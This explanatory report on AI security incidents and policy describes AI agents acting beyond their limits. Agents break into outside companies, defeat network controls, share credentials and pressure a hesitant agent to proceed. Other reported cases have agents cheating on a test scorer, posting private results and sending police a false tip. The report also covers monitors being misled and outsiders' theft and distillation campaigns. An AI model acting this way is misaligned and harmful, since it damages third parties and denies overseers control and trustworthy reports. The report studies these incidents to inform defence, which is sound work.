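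Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of test, and they advised that it could continue. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May.

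### Four breaches by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm that built the tests.

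The worst damage came from Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real.

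The earliest of these breaches happened in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day, sent notices to the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

The search had also missed a set of records. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, after a much wider scan of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

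### Visa applications and a false murder tip

In October Anthropic disclosed several less harmful incidents. Its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. All 20 were incomplete, so the department did not process them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told officials on 8 or 9 October. Its public report of 9 October did not name the agencies involved, and the State Department supplied the number of applications.

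Accounts conflict on when the agents filed the applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, puts all of them between May and August 2026, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* describes one in May followed by 19 in August. All 20 were probably filed in 2026.

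On 18 July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. Anthropic found the message on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

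OpenAI's agents also reached government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

### How long disclosure took

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When those affected knew | When the public knew who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
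| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | By 16 July | 21 July |
| Three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth breach | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | Probably May and August | Anthropic, late September | 8 or 9 October | 9 October |

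Most of the delay in reporting came before the developer noticed anything. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and nine more to report it. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", a complaint that applies more to Anthropic's monitoring than to its candour. The January breach went unnoticed for at least six months. Hugging Face learned of its break-in within days only because it was monitoring its own systems.

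In another case, OpenAI evidently knew about an incident well before disclosing it. One of its unreleased models ignored an instruction to keep some test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the company withdrew the model until it could control it better, but did not disclose the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, it publicised the model's achievements in mathematics.

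### The argument that an AI model is an insider

US government guidance describes insider risk as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) reduce this to two elements, authorised access and a damaging action, and argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models now meet both. The guidance does not require malice, so they do not have to show that a model has intentions. They conclude that the insider risk posed by models is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by staff. Most official definitions still refer to "a person" or "personnel", so insider-risk programmes may not cover software.

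Documented facts support the claim about access. Pistillo and colleagues, writing about government agencies, note that the US military has put AI models on classified networks and that more than 1.3 million people have used its general AI platform. Models also have wide access at AI developers, probably wider than at agencies. In June, Anthropic said Claude was writing over 80 percent of its code, according to Transformer, and a model that writes a company's code can alter much of what the company depends on.

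Until this year, the claim that models will act against an organisation's aims rested mainly on experiments. Pistillo and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and concealed attempts to gain more access. They acknowledge that a model which does these things in a contrived test will not necessarily do them when deployed. Anthropic notes that, in the simulations it runs, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The summer's breaches are better evidence because they happened on real networks, though they support only part of the list. Agents gained access that nobody had given them and used it to do damage, but nobody has reported a model blackmailing its developer outside an experiment.

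The third claim, that the harm resembles that done by a human insider, is an analogy. Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) develops it most fully. Martin used to run the British government's centre for protective security, and Mercer works on AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". They compare human and AI insiders on characteristics such as how deliberate the act is, how far an outside party directs it, how well the insider hides it, when the tendency to do harm first appears and how much access the insider has.

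Some of Martin and Mercer's examples come from experiments. In one, a model playing a stock trader received a confidential tip, traded on it although it had been told that management disapproved, and hid the reason when it reported the trade. Most of the paper's recommendations, however, rest on analogies between models and human insiders. Martin and Mercer liken a model's published documentation to a CV, and the place where a company trained it to an applicant's nationality. They also admit that there is limited evidence for many established methods of managing human insiders, so a developer that applies these methods to its models may be using ones that have never worked especially well on people.

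Most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining, which is one reason background checks miss them. In OpenAI's models, much of the tendency to act outside instructions came from training, before the July tests began. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. In principle, checks on a model before use should therefore be more effective than checks on a job applicant.

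### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Employee misconduct usually involves one person or a few, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model that all share whatever faults its training produced. Six of 141,006 runs went bad, or about one in 23,500, but four of the six hit the same company because they were copies of one model doing the same exercise. When Anthropic later rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts. Two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The overall rate was low mainly because the situation was rare, so it is a poor guide to what will happen when a model is given another badly designed task.

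Copies can also work together. Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, but that is now out of date. Agents using the message board at OpenAI divided up tasks, shared credentials and waited for each other's signals. One agent objected in its written reasoning to running code on Hugging Face without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A human conspiracy of 700 people would almost certainly leak, but these agents had no friends or reporters outside the company to tell.

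The threat of prison cannot deter a model. Martin and Mercer apply deterrence only to the people who might plant or manipulate an AI insider. The nearest equivalent to punishment for a model is training, but training at OpenAI partly reinforced bad behavior. During one run, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded them for it. Governments can still deter the developer. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence and head of a federal task force on AI, told AI companies, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk.

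A model's motives also differ from those of a human insider. Investigators of human insiders look for debts, grievances, ideology or a foreign paymaster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, adds in a 2026 post of the same title that the agents worked out a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. Many already had the answers they needed, but carried on because they had read that the scorer also checked how a solver had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them no marks.

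That record contains no evidence of disloyalty, and Anthropic reported no sign that its models pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or hid what they had done. The models seem to have been overzealous in carrying out their task. This behaviour differs from the secret loyalty that a leader might train into a model, and a test for one could easily miss the other.

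In some ways vetting is easier for a model than for a person. A tester can put the same model through thousands of situations, and Martin and Mercer point out that it never gets tired of answering. But Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that its models would behave this badly, because it had never tested them on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Vetting also goes out of date sooner for a model than for a person, because a model that has been trained further is, for security purposes, partly a different model from the one the company checked.

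Developers can inspect a model far more closely than an employer can an employee. They can read the reasoning it writes before acting, restart it from the middle of an incident with altered evidence, and examine its internal activity. But these methods have faults. Mythos 5's reasoning included firm claims that the internet was a simulation, which led one of Anthropic's newer automated monitors to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. At OpenAI, 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, according to noze.

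A developer can switch off a model without the disciplinary process it might need for an employee. OpenAI had shut down almost all work with the research model's family by 23 July and locked away its weights. But a shutdown depends on someone deciding to order it, and in June the staff on call had decided against it. Stopping one group of agents also left behind access keys from their activity, which a different internal model found on 19 July, regaining administrator rights on an internal service. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has argued that companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task.

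"Functionally indistinguishable" is therefore too strong. A deleted record does the same damage whether an employee or a model deleted it, but almost all the measures a company would take to prevent the deletion differ. The insider label is still worth keeping for the narrower purpose of making clear that the developer gave the model its access, can withdraw it and should monitor how the model uses it.

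### Harm that falls outside the company

All these incidents began inside a developer, but outsiders suffered much of the harm. OpenAI said the July events did not affect its customers' data or its products' operation, although agents gained control of one of its research clusters. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to its sensitive systems, so its own secrets were never at risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face case to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

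A developer that ranks threats by the damage to itself will rank its own agents too low. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance this year that someone steals a training method, which would cost the developer $40 million. The expected loss is $2 million. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that an agent attacks another company, which would cost the developer $2 million and the victims $50 million. The developer's own expected loss from the attack is $200,000, a tenth of the figure for the theft. Including the victims' losses raises it to $5.2 million, so the agent should come first. These numbers are invented, but real ones could easily reverse the ranking in the same way.

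The developer does bear some of the losses. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training, brought in outside investigators and had to rebuild part of its research systems. OpenAI responded because of an alert about what agents were doing on its own network. Anthropic had no such alert, and the first two organisations it contacted had noticed nothing, so it might never have borne any losses from those breaches if it had not searched its records. Anthropic did so and published what it found, but a company that thinks only of its own interests has a reason not to search too carefully.

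### How much the test environments explain

Developers can reply that these were testing accidents. The models ran without the safeguards in customers' versions, in environments where someone had made a mistake, and most had been told to hack something. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been led to believe that everything they could reach was part of an exercise.

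The record supports much of this. All four of Anthropic's serious breaches occurred in tests from the same outside firm, with the same kind of misconfiguration, and proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three breaches it studied in depth. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The scan of 481 million records is also reassuring because it covered many tests and training tasks unrelated to hacking and found no other breach as bad.

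Misconfiguration gave the models the opportunity, but it doesn't explain how they used it. In September Anthropic withdrew much of its earlier defence, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When it re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness.

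The reply fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents there defeated controls meant to stop them rather than using internet access left open by mistake. They did so again after OpenAI repaired the controls, and in one instance used a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. The behaviour also began during ordinary work. In May, two agents with no instructions to attack anything tried to get round the restrictions when they could not reach what their tasks required. One had a spreadsheet to complete and the other needed a file of protein data.

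In the October cases, the tasks were harmless and the models usually had internet access by design. These cases suggest that a model doing routine work will sometimes act on the outside world in ways its developer never intended, although they caused little damage. Serious harm has so far come only from models that a developer had told to hack and had stripped of safeguards. This limits the evidence, but developers will have to keep running such hacking tests for as long as they want to know what their models can do. Anthropic, at least, no longer treats the problem as confined to hacking exercises. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company now monitors most internal work by its agents, and in October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

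## Theft, intrusion and copying by outsiders

Outsiders start without the access that a developer gives its staff and its models. Some have broken in to get it, and others may recruit an employee who already has it. A rival can also open customer accounts and train its own model on the answers the developer's model gives. Outsiders gain different things from each route, and a defence against one may do nothing to stop another.

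### What each kind of theft is worth

Someone who copies a model's weights and has the computers to run them immediately gains that model's capabilities. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA online, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, and within about a week a programmer had the model running on a laptop. The thief falls behind again when the developer finishes its next model, because the thief can learn only some of the developer's methods from the weights. If the developer releases a better model every six months, the thief can match it for six months at most, unless the thief uses the stolen model to speed up their own research.

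Stolen algorithmic insights close less of the gap at first, but they also help with later models. Better methods roughly triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute" by about 15 a year. Suppose a rival is one year behind in both methods and computing power, and steals a year's worth of methods. The rival still has a fifth of the developer's computing power, which equals about 0.6 of a year of combined progress (log 5 / log 15), so the theft cuts the developer's lead from twelve months to about seven. If the rival already had as many chips as the developer, the theft could close the gap completely.

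That estimate overstates the thief's likely gain, because the thief would probably get only some of the methods and need time to make them work. Some insights are useful for only a few weeks before other researchers discover them or something better replaces them. But a thief who doesn't have enough chips to use an insight can sell it to someone who does.

Distillation gives copiers a large set of the original model's good answers, but not its weights. They need a capable model of their own to train on those answers. That model may then approach the original at the skills they targeted, such as coding, while lagging elsewhere. They also can't start until customers can use the original, so they can't distill a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

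### Three break-ins

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. OpenAI said the hacker reached only messaging channels on Slack that were open to all employees. If both accounts are true, staff had been discussing details of GPT-4 where any employee could read them.

The New York Times made the break-in public in July 2024, reporting that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, shared a memo he had written, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", with some board members. The memo warned about what China could do and is not evidence that China was behind the break-in.

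In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI's systems under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that they took less than 72 hours to get from a flaw in OpenAI's public discussion forum to its internal code. They took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, including that of one employee who had connected the company's code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code to prove they had access, then stopped.

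Hacktron dates the break-in to 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. OpenAI reportedly fixed the flaws within 14 hours of hearing about them and paid $6,500. The researchers did not read or download the source code, though they wrote that they could in theory have reached employees' Slack messages and emails too. They had used a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with fewer restrictions for approved security researchers to write a crucial part of the attack, after an earlier Claude model had failed at it.

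In October, Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded by former US government staff, reported that it had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Its researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Its AI agents then found a way in through other suppliers' business software in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, they reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages.

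Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations, and that Anthropic's monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Inc. Russia, summarising the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of hiding some of what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to a minimum.

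Both companies have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells security services to federal agencies and has since announced a partnership with OpenAI, while Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the head of security at another AI company, examined Cathedral's findings, called them serious and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. An unnamed official in the Trump administration argued that if such a young company could get in, China would have little difficulty. That inference is reasonable for staff messages and sales records, but it goes too far for model weights, which none of these intruders is known to have reached.

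Hacktron and Cathedral wanted people to know what they had done, whereas a foreign intelligence service would try to keep its access secret. Public reports therefore give a fair idea of which weaknesses exist, but they are poor evidence of how often spies use them.

### How a shared repository helps an intruder

Hacktron reached a "monorepo", a single repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that anyone who could open it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing code. Some employees had complained for years that this made the company's secrets easy to steal, and that managers cared more about keeping pace with rivals.

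Limiting what each employee can access also limits what an outsider can see, because an intruder who takes over an engineer's account can read everything the engineer can. Suppose a company has 50 secret projects. If every account opens all 50, an intruder needs to hijack only one. If each account opens two, he needs at least 25 to see everything, and each hijacking gives the company another chance to notice him. The drawback of such limits is that engineers can find and reuse one another's work more easily in a shared repository.

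The size of the code used to offer some protection because an intruder could spend weeks looking for anything useful, but an AI agent can now search it for him. Employees' authorized coding agents add to the danger because they often keep broad access even when nobody is using them. Plumb recommends separating an agent's permission to read code from its permission to change it or merge it into the version the company uses. Hacktron's proposed change showed that an outsider could submit code, but not that he could get it accepted.

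OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the weights, or other critical details of its models. If so, Hacktron was still some distance from OpenAI's most valuable secrets. But some sensitive work may be kept outside those separate repositories, and the company did not say how many employees can open them.

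### RAND's levels for protecting insights

Restricting what employees can see is central to RAND's framework for protecting algorithmic insights. Each of its five levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matches one of RAND's five classes of attacker. A company chooses an insight, such as a new training method, and the attacker it wants to keep out, and the framework describes the protection the company would probably need. The company also has to secure the weights of the relevant models, since a thief may be able to infer some methods from the weights.

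Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain an insight, including six that they added to RAND's earlier list for weights. They asked experts how feasible each was and how far a defender could counter it, then compared the answers to look for gaps in protection. The experts rated approaching people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. For example, an amateur who cannot break into an isolated data centre can still ask a talkative researcher at a conference what she is working on.

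ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, divisions within the computer network and checks on suppliers. ISL4 and ISL5 include restrictions on employees' private lives, isolated and shielded rooms, and vetting to government standards.

From ISL2 upwards, the framework increasingly relies on compartmentalisation, which gives each person and computer only the part of a secret needed for a particular job. The study found no strong relationship between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so a company that guards only its most valuable insights may still find some of them hard to protect. The same training method may also exist in code, in a design document and in several researchers' memories, so moving the code to a separate repository protects only one copy.

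The framework is designed to keep insights secret, so it gives little help against an intruder who wants to alter a model rather than copy its design. It also does not rank the measures within each level, so a company that could afford only half of ISL3 would have to decide for itself which measures to buy.

### Why a company cannot keep out the most capable states alone

The most capable attackers in RAND's ranking can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation. The largest AI companies could match that sum, but to defend against these attackers they also need knowledge, legal powers and equipment that they cannot simply buy.

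Intelligence services may know about flaws years before anyone else and may keep them secret for their own use, and a company cannot repair a flaw it doesn't know about. The number of possible attacks also makes defense harder. If, for illustration, a company had a 98 percent chance of stopping each of RAND's 44 kinds of attack, and the results were independent, its chance of stopping all of them would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 percent. A state that tried every kind would therefore have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding with at least one.

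Vetting is also difficult because a company can check an applicant's criminal record and former employers but cannot search intelligence files for his contacts with foreign officials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 may be impossible without government help.

Developers also depend on chips, servers and software that other companies make. For SL5, RAND's 2024 study suggested using only software that the developer had written itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. A frontier developer uses many programs, some of which volunteers maintain in their spare time. Replacing these programs would take years and might introduce new flaws, because a tool with a few hundred users gets much less testing than one with millions. The developer would also have to hire more engineers, which would increase the number of insiders.

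Some of the necessary hardware did not exist when RAND wrote that study. RAND called for new devices that would let a company use a model while keeping its weights sealed inside. Even these devices would not solve the problem of sabotage. A company can limit how much data leaves an isolated network, since it rarely needs to send out terabytes. But training requires bringing in huge amounts of outside data, and an attacker may have tampered with some of it.

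The case that a company cannot reach SL5 alone is strong, though it rests on expert judgement rather than tests against real states. SL3 and SL4 are still worth pursuing because each improvement reduces the number of governments and criminal groups able to steal a model, and a leading state that did steal one would probably try to keep it from everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the higher levels to start planning now for secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, which can take years.

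### Copying a model by asking it questions

Even perfect isolation of the weights would not prevent distillation, because the copier uses the same service as every other customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the record a model makes as it works through a task. OpenAI hides this record from customers because it could help them reproduce the model's abilities.

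The effort to copy OpenAI's model capabilities began on 1 July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or about four per user, too few for a simple limit on each account to catch. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Some operators got around the encryption on the model's reasoning by pasting the encrypted text into a separate conversation and getting a model there to write it out in plain text.

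Independent researchers had reported similar weaknesses, which OpenAI confirmed. The company did not say how many of the campaign's requests succeeded or which models the operators had targeted, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It could not tell whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation, and it did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming the company. Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The requests are therefore better established than the identity of the people who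 made them.

Anthropic has made larger accusations and explained more of its reasons. In February 2026 it said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, based on data attached to the requests, the computer systems behind them and how their timing matched MiniMax's product plans. Anthropic attributed other exchanges to Moonshot by matching request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is more persuasive than an unexplained accusation, but outsiders cannot check the data, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names.

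More recently, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Wildeford reports in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Google has also published evidence of distillation by Chinese companies.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six companies, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic named, of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". A White House memo in April had accused China itself of a deliberate campaign, according to ASIS International. The agencies' wording supports only the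 weaker claim that the government likely knew about the extraction, not that it ordered it.

Some details in the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, months before either of those models came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The agencies also include GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model for free.

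Distillation appears to have been less central to these companies' development than the agencies claim when they call it the "critical core." DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would have been less than 1 percent of the total. Distilled answers are useful even in small volumes, because developers rely on fairly small amounts of good data to teach skills such as reasoning after the main training. But they could not have replaced the main training, or the chips and engineers it required.

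The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, saying it omits the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said the figure covered only the final training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Distillation probably saved DeepSeek time and money, but nobody has shown how much it narrowed the American lead.

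Companies outside China also use distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and objects to American companies describing it as theft. The US agencies also accept that it can be legitimate. Their complaint is easier to defend when it concerns fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use than when it suggests that learning from another model's answers is wrong in itself.

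Banning accounts has had limited success. Just Security reports that when Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours, and that a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated requests. The US agencies advise developers to look for signs such as round-the-clock use, and to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also suggest moving suspects to weaker models without telling them. An honest customer whose software runs all night could then pay for a strong model and unknowingly receive a worse one. A developer could completely prevent outsiders from distilling its best model by keeping it for internal use, but it would lose the revenue, and its leaders would have exclusive access to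 the model.

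## The argument that staying ahead of rivals comes first

A rival can also harm a developer without stealing or copying anything, by building a more capable model first. Many people in government and industry think this danger matters more than any other. If they are right, a developer should accept more risk from its own staff and models rather than slow down. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whoever leads in AI will largely decide how it changes the world.
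2. If the wrong rival led, the harm would be worse than anything the developer's own employees, executives or models are likely to do.
3. Safeguards against those employees, executives and models slow the developer down.
4. A developer that slows down loses its lead.

### Who puts speed first

In September 2026 President Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him alongside Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who in August stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In October Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's task force on AI, named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors. "We need to stay ahead of them," he told CNBC, according to Asianet Newsable. He also said the United States had to lead responsibly,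 which leaves some room for safeguards.

Others make the argument by opposing a slowdown. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump against a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. Amodei accepts part of the argument, saying that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote the memo about China, published a more careful version of this argument in 2024. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" some of it later, by spending extra months on safety when AI started to improve itself very quickly. That only works if whoever holds the lead is then willing to use it this way, and Rendall and his co-authors point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent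 AI would pursue the goals people intended.

### What a lead would decide

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the strongest form of the argument assumes that the first state to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, would gain a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the system's abilities would have to jump so quickly that other states had no time to build their own or to interfere. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding an enemy's submarines, because a state that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons could refuse demands.

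Nobody knows whether either condition would hold. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, a country a few months behind can probably keep rough military parity. How well a country uses AI in its factories and armed forces may then matter more than whether it has the best model. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead, by how much and for how long, and why energy, manufacturing and alliances should stop mattering. American companies have led for several years and made a great deal of money, but this has not allowed the United States to dictate to China.

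The more modest claim that a lead is useful is easier to defend. The leading developer is first to discover dangerous abilities in its models, such as finding flaws in common software, and can warn others before a less careful company has models with the same abilities. It also has more influence over standards. Losing these advantages for a few months would be a setback but not a catastrophe.

The argument also changes when a company makes it instead of a government. Trump and Clayton are talking about countries, while OpenAI's closest rivals are American. If OpenAI spent a month on safeguards and Anthropic overtook it, OpenAI's shareholders would lose money, but the American lead over China would stay about the same.

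### Whether a rival's lead would be worse

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they describe a case in which it looks rational. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and gain military dominance, which it considers exactly as bad as losing control. Building then looks half as risky as holding back, so the United States builds.

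The result depends heavily on treating the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose instead that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that Chinese dominance would be 40 percent as bad as a loss of control. Holding back then has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 0.092 on a scale where losing control counts as 1. Building has an expected loss of 0.1, so holding back is slightly better. Building becomes the better choice if Chinese dominance is more than about 44 percent as bad as losing control. People who agree about the technology may therefore still disagree about racing because they differ on how bad it would be to live under a rival's power.

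The example also leaves out misuse of the system at home. Rendall and his co-authors note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. If there were also a 10 percent chance of such a dictatorship whenever the United States kept control, and it were as bad as the other outcomes, the total risk from building would rise to 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and the original case for building would almost disappear.

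The 20 percent chance of a Chinese project also depends partly on American policy. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think China might feel compelled to start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already is. The distillation campaigns show that Chinese companies want to catch up commercially, but they are weaker evidence of what the Chinese state intends.

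American policy has also been inconsistent. The US government has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, allowing some exports of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. If it thought Chinese leadership in AI would be a disaster, it would presumably be more reluctant to allow these sales.

### How many weeks of delay a lead can absorb

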